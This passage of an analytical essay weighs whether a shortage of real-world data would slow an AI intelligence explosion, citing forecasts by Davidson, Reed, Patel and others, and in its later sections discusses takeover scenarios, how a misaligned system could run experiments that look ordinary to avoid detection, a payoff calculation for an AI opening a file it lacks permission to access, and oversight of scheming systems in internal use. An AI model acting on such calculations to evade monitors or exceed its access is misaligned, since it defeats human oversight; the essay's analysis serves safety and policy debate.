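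| Software intelligence explosion | Little effect | A slowdown once AI needs better examples than people can supply | A slowdown when AI invents methods that nobody has written about |
| AI learns the rest of the economy's jobs | Little effect if AI learns from as few examples as people | Little effect if AI can learn from messy records, as people do | The main gap, which Davidson expects companies to close quickly |

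In the first row, Davidson concedes a good deal to Reed, accepting that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research and that companies might have to build training material for most parts of the job. The two disagree more sharply about what happens once AI research is automated.

Davidson expects the quantity of data to cause little trouble during an intelligence explosion, because better software reaches the same ability with less computing and less data. Researchers also don't need a new dataset for each experiment, since they can test a thousand training methods on the same text.

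Improving the quality of data is harder. Companies have done it largely by finding or buying better human work. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. Davidson calls the best material that companies can easily get this way the "human-quality ceiling". An AI that is better than the bankers can't learn much from copying them, so it would have to make better examples itself. It could think about a problem for a long time and then train on the result, as AlphaGo Zero's network did with its own searches. People can also write some problems that they could not solve themselves and check the answers.

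Go and mathematics show that training data can exceed human quality where a verifier exists. Davidson forecasts that this will also work for research judgement, which has no good verifier. Davidson also suggests checking whether progress has slowed in the many areas where data has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If it hasn't, the ceiling probably has little effect.

Davidson calls the coverage problem during the explosion the "paradigm tax". Today's models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They can work with the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invented a replacement, the only material on it would be a few of the AI's own papers. The AI might therefore fall behind human researchers at using methods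 it invented, even if it matched them on existing ones.

A company could help its models learn a new method by having AI write a large and varied collection of examples that use it, or by developing models that learn from fewer examples. Davidson thinks both would work but would take time. It is well established that current models learn poorly from a few documents, but any estimate of how much time or money these remedies would take is a guess.

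A reader of the Forethought essay suggested that good research judgement at a fast-moving frontier may itself depend on learning from few examples. If so, the explosion might not start until AI had roughly human sample efficiency. Davidson partly addresses this in his footnotes, where he says that people, while still involved, can do the parts of the work for which there is little data. He adds that without them, AI could rely on constant checking and very long periods of thought, though this would be much less efficient.

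Davidson concludes that data problems would slow the intelligence explosion but probably wouldn't make it take more than twice as long, a figure he did not calculate.

### Delays that shrink and delays that do not

Davidson argues that AI progress would still accelerate, assuming a shortage of data slows every stage by the same proportion. In the Forethought essay's example, AI with no data problem would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data makes each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

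An intelligence explosion can keep accelerating if the time needed to get new data shrinks as the AI improves. A faster AI writes training examples faster, but it still has to wait for a crop, a court ruling or a clinical trial. Even if the AI did its own part of each step four times as fast as the last, a step that needed three months of contact with the world would take at least three months.

| Step | No data problem | Each step takes 50% longer | Each step waits three months |
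|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| Second | 1 month | 1.5 months | 4 months |
| Third | 0.25 months | 0.375 months | 3.25 months |

In the last column, each step is still shorter than the one before, so progress accelerates. But the acceleration fades because no step can take less than three months. Davidson's argument is therefore much stronger for AI research than for subjects whose experiments are limited by the pace of real-world processes.

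### How far waiting limits the pace

A simple formula gives the size of this effect. Let $w$ be the share of a research cycle that people currently spend waiting on the world, and let thinking take up the rest. If thinking becomes $s$ times as fast and better planning cuts the waiting by a factor of $k$, the whole cycle speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{w}{k} + \dfrac{1-w}{s}}$$

Suppose 20% of the cycle is spent waiting for experiments and an AI thinks 100 times as fast as people. The cycle then takes $0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208$ of its old length, so it is 4.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would only make it 5 times as fast. If the AI also chooses its experiments well enough to need half as many, the cycle takes 0.108 of its old length and is about 9.3 times as fast.

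| Share of the cycle spent waiting | Same experiments | Half the experiments | A tenth of the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 times as fast | 67 | 92 |
| 5% | 17 | 29 | 69 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 9.3 | 36 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 18 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 11 |

If waiting takes up 20% of the original cycle, making thinking 100 times as fast makes the whole cycle 4.8 times as fast, and 96% of the time that remains is waiting. It then makes sense to do much more thinking to avoid an experiment. Even if halving the number of experiments took ten times as much thinking, the cycle would be 5.6 times as fast as the original.

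Halving the experiments here means halving the number of rounds, since running fewer tests in a round saves no time. The formula measures how fast cycles go but not how much each one achieves, and a better researcher might both finish each round sooner and learn more from it.

It also does not give the value of $w$. The share is probably small for software and large for studies of ageing, and few organisations have measured it. Much of the disagreement about the pace of progress could arise because forecasters have different subjects in mind.

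### Three hundred years of experience in four months

After the explosion, Davidson's AI would be superhuman at AI research but would still lack data on most jobs. The Forethought essay proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras. In four months, they would produce

$$1{,}000 \times \tfrac{4}{12} \approx 333$$

years of experience, or about seven full careers. Where a skill belongs to one particular post, the AI would have to follow the one person who does it, like an apprentice.

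At 2,000 working hours a year, Davidson's 333 years is about 670,000 hours. Reed's guess for programming, "tens of billions of hours", is about 30,000 times as large if it means 20 billion. But Reed is describing AI at current levels of talent and computing, while Davidson assumes an AI that learns about as efficiently as people do. Today's models use at least 100,000 times as many tokens as a person, so closing that gap would more than account for the difference. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but Davidson's case depends heavily on sample efficiency.

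The recordings would also lack long-term results, and adding more cameras would not fix this. If a thousand people were recorded at work for four months, none of the recordings would show how a decision turned out five years later. An AI could still learn from them how to balance accounts or fit a boiler, but they would prepare it poorly for choosing which products a company should develop, unless it could learn the long-term results from older documents.

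Davidson is more uncertain about whether companies would share their data at all, but argues that AI trained on it could create so much value that the AI company could pay a firm more than it would ever earn on its own. A firm that still refused could instead accept a private version of the model.

The essay's footnotes describe how such a deal could still fail. In their example, three firms supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, but the third firm would control the scarce ingredient and take $4 of that. No two firms want to sell first, because their combined earnings would fall from $2 to $1. An arrangement where all three sell isn't stable either, because at least one firm would earn $3 or less and could get $4 by holding out. All three would gain by negotiating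 terms together, but they might fail to agree.

Davidson nevertheless expects holdouts in competitive industries to adopt AI once one firm does so and begins to undercut the rest. The one-year forecast follows from that expectation, which is an economic judgement rather than a finding about machine learning. The expectation applies much less to hospitals, schools and governments, which rarely lose customers to a faster rival.

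Reed accepts that an AI company could record workers or even build its own factories to get data, but counts that as contact with the economy and expects it to be slow and very expensive. Both sides therefore agree that the AI would need records of real work. They disagree about whether collecting and using them would take months or years. The time needed depends mainly on how well the AI learns.

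### Would a learning method transfer?

Davidson argues that AI researchers could develop an efficient way of learning inside a data centre and then apply it almost anywhere. Trained networks often generalise badly, but on this view learning methods generalise better. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. Engineers developed the Transformer for language, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped the human brain for life on the savannah, yet people use it for string theory.

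Davidson's examples are real, but they support a weaker conclusion than he draws. AlphaZero's method worked across several games, but they all had exact rules and a clear winner. It looks ahead by applying those rules, which nobody can write down for a salary negotiation. People also remember the Transformer because it spread widely, while methods that worked on one kind of problem and failed elsewhere are easy to forget.

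A method can transfer to a new field without producing equally good results there. The same network designs work for text and for robots, but robots remain far behind. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas AI systems that had received millions of hours of demonstrations still could not do complex, open-ended physical tasks.

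The comparison with evolution is also awkward because Davidson needs transfer in the opposite direction. Human brains developed through contact with physical objects and other people, and later coped with algebra. Davidson needs a method developed on algebra and computer code to cope with physical objects and other people. Davidson answers that evolution was not directed at transfer, whereas an AI company can aim for it, measure it and try again.

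The Forethought essay describes how researchers would develop a learning method on programming and mathematics, then see how quickly it learned quite different digital tasks, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. They would also try a few tasks in the physical world. If the method failed, they would change it and repeat the process.

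This plan is sensible and weakens Reed's claim that nobody could judge a learning method without deploying AI throughout the economy. A test of transfer needs only a sample of real tasks, which a company could arrange with a few hundred paid volunteers. But the tasks must not all share the features of most digital tasks, which give quick feedback, keep a complete record and allow another attempt. A method that relies on those features could pass ten digital tests and still fail at repairing a roof.

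Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, takes this possibility seriously. Patel spoke to him and two other researchers in September in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), the guests considered what might explain it if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. Millidge answered that a gap between simulation and reality might persist, leaving AI that excels on every benchmark but never copes fully with the real world.

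Another guest, Charlie O'Neill, described a practical obstacle to learning on the job. When engineers give a model hundreds of small updates for one company's work, most training methods make it lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning does less damage, but it also adds little new knowledge. Davidson is more hopeful about leaving the network fixed and letting it learn within its working memory, which already takes far fewer examples. Davidson thinks this memory would have to store something richer than words, and nobody has shown that it can hold all the knowledge a profession requires.

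Social tasks are a further problem because people may behave differently when dealing with AI. Reed credits the researcher Herbie Bradley with pointing out that the tasks themselves may shift as AI spreads. To learn how customers treat an AI salesperson, somebody has to let it make the same offers that human sales staff make, because recordings of 1,000 human sales staff would show only how customers treat humans.

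### Where other forecasters stand

In June, Patel's position was close to Reed's. In an essay from Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimated that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He concluded that companies would need enormous amounts of expert work for every skill they wanted a model to have.

Patel also argued that larger models would not close the gap, using a formula from the 2022 study behind the Chinchilla language model. It predicts a model's error $L$ from its number of parameters $N$ and the number of tokens $D$ it trains on:

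$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The study's exponents were about 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$. When a company divides its computing between size and data in the best way, the middle term is $\beta/\alpha$, or about 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term. The last term could then be 1.82 times as large for the same total error, and the data needed would fall by a factor of

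$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to ten. That is tiny compared with a gap of several hundred thousand, so human learning must differ in some way other than size. However, the formula describes one family of training methods and doesn't predict what a new method could do.

By November, Patel had reversed position on the forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reasons were AI's rapid success in mathematics and signs that it was already speeding up AI research. Patel had come to think that AI could solve the problem of inefficient learning, since AI research, like mathematics, offers clear tests of success, but had not concluded that current models already learn efficiently.

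Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is defining those tests, which takes data and training environments. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that several good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also argued that the people who improve training data are mostly machine-learning researchers with no expertise in other fields, so an automated researcher could do the same work. That argument is reasonable for filtering web pages but less convincing for expert examples, which Patel's June essay had described as highly specific to each profession.

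Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil told Patel that there is perhaps a 10–20% chance of a software-driven explosion in the next three years. In such an explosion, AI would make many years of progress with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and non-synthetic data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

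Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, took the other side of that discussion. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects AI's need for so much data to then "melt away relatively quickly". On this account, an intelligence explosion can start without efficient learning and then produce it. Davidson shares this view and still held it in November, as Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) shows.

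Amodei's position depends on whether the missing data concerns a skill or a fact. Reed describes Amodei as expecting automated AI research to make other abilities almost trivial to acquire, which is close to Davidson's view on skills. For facts that only a sequence of experiments can reveal, Amodei accepts delays. Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in ten years, a speed-up of five to ten times. The formula for research cycles gives about the same range when 20% of the work is waiting and AI at best halves the number of experiments. A dramatic forecast can therefore already allow for a good deal of waiting, though the match proves nothing about biology.

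### Experiments that could settle the matter

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI think that little more can be learned from past trends. The records of research effort and software quality are poor, and the usual economic models were not built for millions of AI researchers. They propose controlled experiments instead. Some would measure how much of the progress in AI software came from better data. Others would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets, or test whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones. They write that they might think an intelligence explosion less likely if data turned out to explain most of the progress.

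Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment of the first kind. They trained small models using combinations of public datasets and published training recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025, then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they cut the computing needed by a factor of about 44.

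By Ho and Whitfill's standard, this makes an explosion less likely. Patel draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because much of the improvement came from better filtering, which AI could test and refine inside a data centre. Davidson's ceiling limits how far that can go. Filtering picks out the best of what people have written, and Patel and Han warn that there is a limit to how much it can improve a fixed collection. They also caution that their models were small, and that large ones may gain less from careful selection. Better recipes also make very large training runs possible, but a test of this size would not show that advantage.

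None of this tests whether a learning method transfers. Researchers could test that with a similar experiment. They would take the best learning methods from several different years, give each the same prior training data, and count the hours of practice each needed to reach a trained worker's standard at jobs its developers had never considered. The jobs would include digital work, physical work, and work that involves persuading or caring for people.

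Suppose a human trainee needs 500 hours to learn to supervise a warehouse. If a new AI system needed about the same number, and also matched human trainees in nursing and sales, Reed could still say that skill requires practice but would have to give up the forecast of a slow spread. If the hours needed fell steeply each year for unfamiliar software but barely changed for the warehouse, Davidson would have to accept that digital progress was not transferring. An intermediate result is quite possible, with fast transfer to some physical work and little to jobs that depend on trust.

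Video games may provide early evidence on whether Reed or Davidson is right. Erdil told Patel that by the end of 2027 AI should be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game shop. The amount of practice it needs will matter as well as whether it wins. A system that finished an unfamiliar game after ten hours of play would support Davidson, but one that needed a million hours would show only that AI can learn a game with enough practice.

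AI companies already hold much of the relevant evidence, including how many expert examples they buy for each new skill and whether that number is falling. If automated research had been under way for a year and each new skill still took an engineer a week, that would be strong evidence against Davidson's forecast. Cotra and Denain found that pretraining loss has been falling seven times faster since early 2026, and this finding would be more informative if OpenAI published how much of the change came from new data. Limits on computing power are a separate obstacle. One of them is that some methods help only in large training runs, but Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this would not slow an explosion much.

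## Whether the need for data would delay or expose a dangerous system

People who expect AI to need data from the real world often find this reassuring, either because collecting the data would take time or because people would see it happening. Either can be true without the other. A ten-year drug trial is slow but arouses little suspicion, while a break-in at a hospital's records office might take minutes and be noticed immediately. Less reassuringly, a system that would benefit from more data also has a reason to go and get it.

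### Knowing the laws of physics and using them

After analysing the falling apple, titotal concluded that even the greatest intelligence cannot make some deductions without the right observations and equipment. A real AI would have a large advantage over one that had seen only three frames of video, because it could look up the known laws of physics. In a follow-up essay, titotal argued that a real AI still often could not calculate what those laws imply in time for the answer to be useful.

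The essay's main example is the band gap of a material, a range of energies that its electrons can't have. The band gap helps determine the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. In principle it follows from a single equation, Schrödinger's. But all the electrons affect one another, so an exact calculation has to cover every combination of their positions. With $N$ electrons and $K$ possible positions along each of three directions, that takes

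$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. For a salt crystal with 28 electrons in its repeating unit and only ten positions in each direction, this is $10^{84}$, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. titotal compares two of them, supposing that the quicker one takes a minute for 100 electrons on a supercomputer. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and that of the more accurate one with the fourth power:

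| Electrons | Quick method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | About 17 hours | About 2 years |
| 10,000 | About 2 years | About 19,000 years |

The quick method often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In the results titotal cites, even the accurate method was off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

When a system can't calculate an answer, it has to experiment. titotal expects experimenting to slow down an AI that is trying to take power, cause it to make mistakes, and give people more chances to discover it. titotal applies this to one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which an AI designs microscopic machines that work almost at the first attempt, and guesses there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of the scenario's five steps would need many trials. This is roughly the result if the steps are independent and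 each has a 40% chance of working without many trials, since $0.4^5 \approx 0.01$.

### What the replies establish

Several readers accepted much of the physics but disputed what follows from it. One pointed out that a problem with no practical general solution can still be easy in particular cases. No known method quickly finds the shortest route through every possible set of cities, but the route is easy to find for many actual sets. An AI with a goal could look for a version of its problem that it can solve.

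Another reader mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Solving the exact equations is infeasible there too, but AlphaFold is a very good shortcut, learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades. The example shows that calculation can replace new experiments where people have already done a great many.

Readers also objected that ruling out one plan is little evidence against the others. If there were 100 unrelated plans, each with a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 63%. But real plans share weaknesses, and an AI whose first attempt failed might not get a second. titotal replied that some tasks really are impossible and that anyone who believes in a workable plan should describe it. That is a fair demand in a debate, but people responsible for safety can't assume that no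 workable plan exists just because nobody has described one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the general argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that the need for experiments may limit how fast an AI can act, but think the limit is much weaker than it looks. They say a fast thinker could find quicker tests, or build something that works whichever theory turns out to be right. They give the example of GPS satellites, whose engineers provided one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. This is easy with one open question, but with ten open questions with two possible answers each, the device would have to work in 1,024 different cases.

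They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of a fifteen-year plan because better methods let it map most of the genome in the last two years. The project still took thirteen years. How much of that time an AI could have saved depends on whether it could have worked out the better methods at the start by thought alone, or whether finding them required the early years of laboratory work.

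*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out a tension in it. They argue that nobody, however clever, can predict the detailed results of evolution or of AI training, yet they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn to design new forms of life. If living things are as unpredictable as the book claims, the AI would have to test its designs, and the tests would be slow. The review adds that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which could also ask other AI systems for advice.

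History offers some evidence about how long such testing takes. *Contra EY*, another reply to Yudkowsky, contrasts fast projects with new technologies. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but it had decades of aviation to draw on. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. The essay predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labour. That forecast treats calendar time as serial time, but testing wasn't continuous over those 23 years, and inventors often waited for money, customers or an idea. The Wright brothers' example is evidence that there would be a delay, but not a good basis for estimating how long it would be.

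### Slow work that nobody finds suspicious

titotal suggests watching for experiments by AI systems, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. The case for this is partly arithmetic. If a project takes $n$ trials and each has an independent chance $q$ of alerting someone, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each trial has a 1% chance of alerting someone ($q$ = 1%), ten trials have about a 10% chance of doing so, and 300 trials have a 95% chance. Working faster makes discovery more likely because it takes more trials. Finding the harmful dose in two months instead of ten took 62 trials instead of ten, which would raise the chance of discovery from about 10% to 46%.

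Exposure depends, however, on $q$ and on whether the trials look unusual. Operators may run them willingly, as at Ginkgo Bioworks, where people bought chemicals and loaded machines for GPT-5 because they wanted the results. A company that asks its AI for a better battery expects it to order tests. If the system had some further aim, the same tests could serve that aim too, and observers would see only an ordinary research project. The work would take just as long, but the delay would not warn them.

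Even a good monitor would raise mostly false alarms if dangerous requests were rare. Suppose laboratories receive a million AI-designed requests a year, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor that flags 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones would flag about ten dangerous requests and 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as who asked for the work and what else the system had been doing.

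A system may also receive useful data without requesting any tests. More than a billion people use AI, and many of them describe their jobs, machines and problems to it. When they try its advice and report back, they in effect run a test for it. But a model doesn't automatically learn from its conversations, because the company decides what to train on and much business data is off limits. Users also rarely report long-term results. Data from users therefore makes it harder to recognise data collection as a danger sign, but does little to shorten experiments that are inherently slow.

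Another reply is that a system may not need to learn much to be dangerous. A driver can cause a serious crash without knowing how to design a car. Likewise, an AI might do great harm with existing technology or with access people have already given it, long before it could cure a disease or run a factory. Arguments that biology is hard to master don't cover such cases.

Human extinction, the most extreme outcome, would be harder for an AI to cause. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, says his team thinks an AI would have to make extinction its aim, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep going without human support. Each requirement gives people a chance to stop it. But critics of the study noted that an AI could take control of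 a country or cause a lasting disaster without meeting all of them.

The need for data can even make it worse to discover a danger late. If AI becomes broadly capable only by working in hospitals, factories and government offices, people will have years to watch it and will probably see many failures. But by the time it is capable enough to be dangerous, those organisations may depend on it, and switching it off could badly disrupt their work.

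### Why free information never looks bad to an ideal agent

I. J. Good, who predicted the intelligence explosion, also proved the best-known theorem about the value of information. Under this theorem, an ideally rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free information before making a decision. Good published it in 1967, but *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in an unpublished note and that Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931.

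Suppose a firm can either launch a product or drop it. A launch earns $100,000 if demand is high and loses $100,000 if demand is low. The firm thinks there is a 60% chance that demand is high, so a launch is worth $20,000 on average. Dropping the product earns nothing, so the firm launches.

Now suppose the firm can first see a free survey that gives the right answer 80% of the time. It will launch if the survey predicts high demand and drop the product otherwise:

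| Actual demand | Survey's prediction | Probability | Firm's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 48% | Launch | $100,000 gain |
| Low | High | 8% | Launch | $100,000 loss |
| High | Low | 12% | Drop | $0 |
| Low | Low | 32% | Drop | $0 |

The average result is now $48,000 minus $8,000, or $40,000, so the survey doubles the firm's expected payoff. In 12% of cases, though, the survey leads the firm to skip a good launch. If the survey were right only 55% of the time, the firm would do best to launch whatever the result, so the survey would be useless but do no harm.

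In general, let $A_j$ be the agent's options, $e_k$ the possible results of looking, and $U$ the payoff. Good's theorem is

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_j \mathbb{E}[U(A_j) \mid e_k] \;\ge\; \max_j \mathbb{E}[U(A_j)]$$

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side is never smaller, because the agent can still choose the option that seemed best beforehand, whatever the result. If it always did so, its average payoff would equal the right side. Choosing the best option for each result can only match or improve on this. The two sides differ only if some result would change the agent's choice.

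### When the theorem fails

Getting the information must take no money, time or risk, which rules out an experiment that might destroy the agent. It must also leave the odds and the agent's options unchanged. A free genetic test can break this condition, because people whose insurers may ask for the result could lose the chance of cheap insurance. The agent must also update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and expect to choose well afterwards, with the same goals it has now.

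Philosophers disagree about how widely Good's theorem holds. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its unrestricted conclusion clearly false. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible decision rules, the theorem does not extend to agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that it may fail more widely. They advise making one's action depend on the answer to a question, and looking at the evidence first only when that is a way to do so.

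### What it implies about AI systems

The theorem applies whether the agent's goal is harmful or harmless, so an AI's search for information is poor evidence of bad intentions. The agents that read old logs in ARIA's alloy test were seeking information, as the theorem's ideal agent would, to do the task ARIA had set them. The theorem doesn't show that current AI systems will seek information, because it assumes an ideal agent with fixed goals and exact probabilities, and nobody has shown that a language model behaves like one.

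Access that people have not granted is rarely free. Suppose the survey is in a file that an AI system has no permission to open. If the system opens it, there is a chance $d$ that someone notices and cancels the project, which makes the payoff zero. Opening the file is then worth

$$(1-d) \times \$40{,}000$$

and beats the $20,000 from launching without it only if $d$ is below one half. With a heavier penalty, a smaller chance of discovery would be enough to deter the system. This works only on a system that expects people to notice and that cares about the penalty, but it shows that exposure and motive affect each other. Better monitoring can catch a system that takes data, and can also make taking it a bad bet.

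The strength of the motive depends on the system's goal. A system summarising one document gains almost nothing from a second database, but one with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible over decades, could use nearly any information or resource. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that extreme amounts of resources would plausibly stay useful to such a system, because they would help it influence the world and process information. The paper also takes seriously the claim that a misaligned system (one with goals its makers did not intend) would try to take over, but says that settling the matter would ultimately require extensive empirical evidence.

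### Where oversight should look

Reed draws two policy conclusions from the need for data. One is that the growing attention to AI that companies use internally "may well be misplaced". If progress depends on putting AI to work in the economy, as Reed argues, the policies that matter would concern how it spreads there. The other is that organisations with valuable data have more power than they realise and should use it. Reed says Ukraine is already doing so, and thinks Europe could do the same with its scientific and industrial data. AI companies might respond by entering one industry after another.

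Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, take the opposite view of internal use. They expect the most advanced systems to be used first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. They worry most about a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. A company might unknowingly use such a system for AI research, where it could gain resources and influence its successors. They also worry that a company could gain enormous power without outsiders noticing. They recommend testing for scheming before internal use, controlling who can use the strongest systems, and sharing key safety information with government.

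Companies already use their models internally well before release. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. California now requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. METR notes that developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These reports can include only what the company itself has discovered. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* goes further and proposes 23 measures, including legal protection for whistleblowers and more openness about how far companies have automated their research.

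Internal oversight could still be important even if Reed's forecast is right. AI research and software need the least outside data, so outsiders would have the least to notice there, and a system that was superhuman only in those fields could still cause serious harm. Reed's argument is a good reason to add oversight of AI in the wider economy, but it does little to justify taking attention away from the laboratories.

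Data holders have less leverage the more efficiently AI learns. If a system needs millions of records of a job, an industry that owns them could demand safety conditions as well as money. According to Davidson, 1,000 volunteers in each job might be enough, in which case a firm that refused to share its records would cause little delay. Some records would still be hard to replace, such as a hospital's files on how its patients fared over thirty years.
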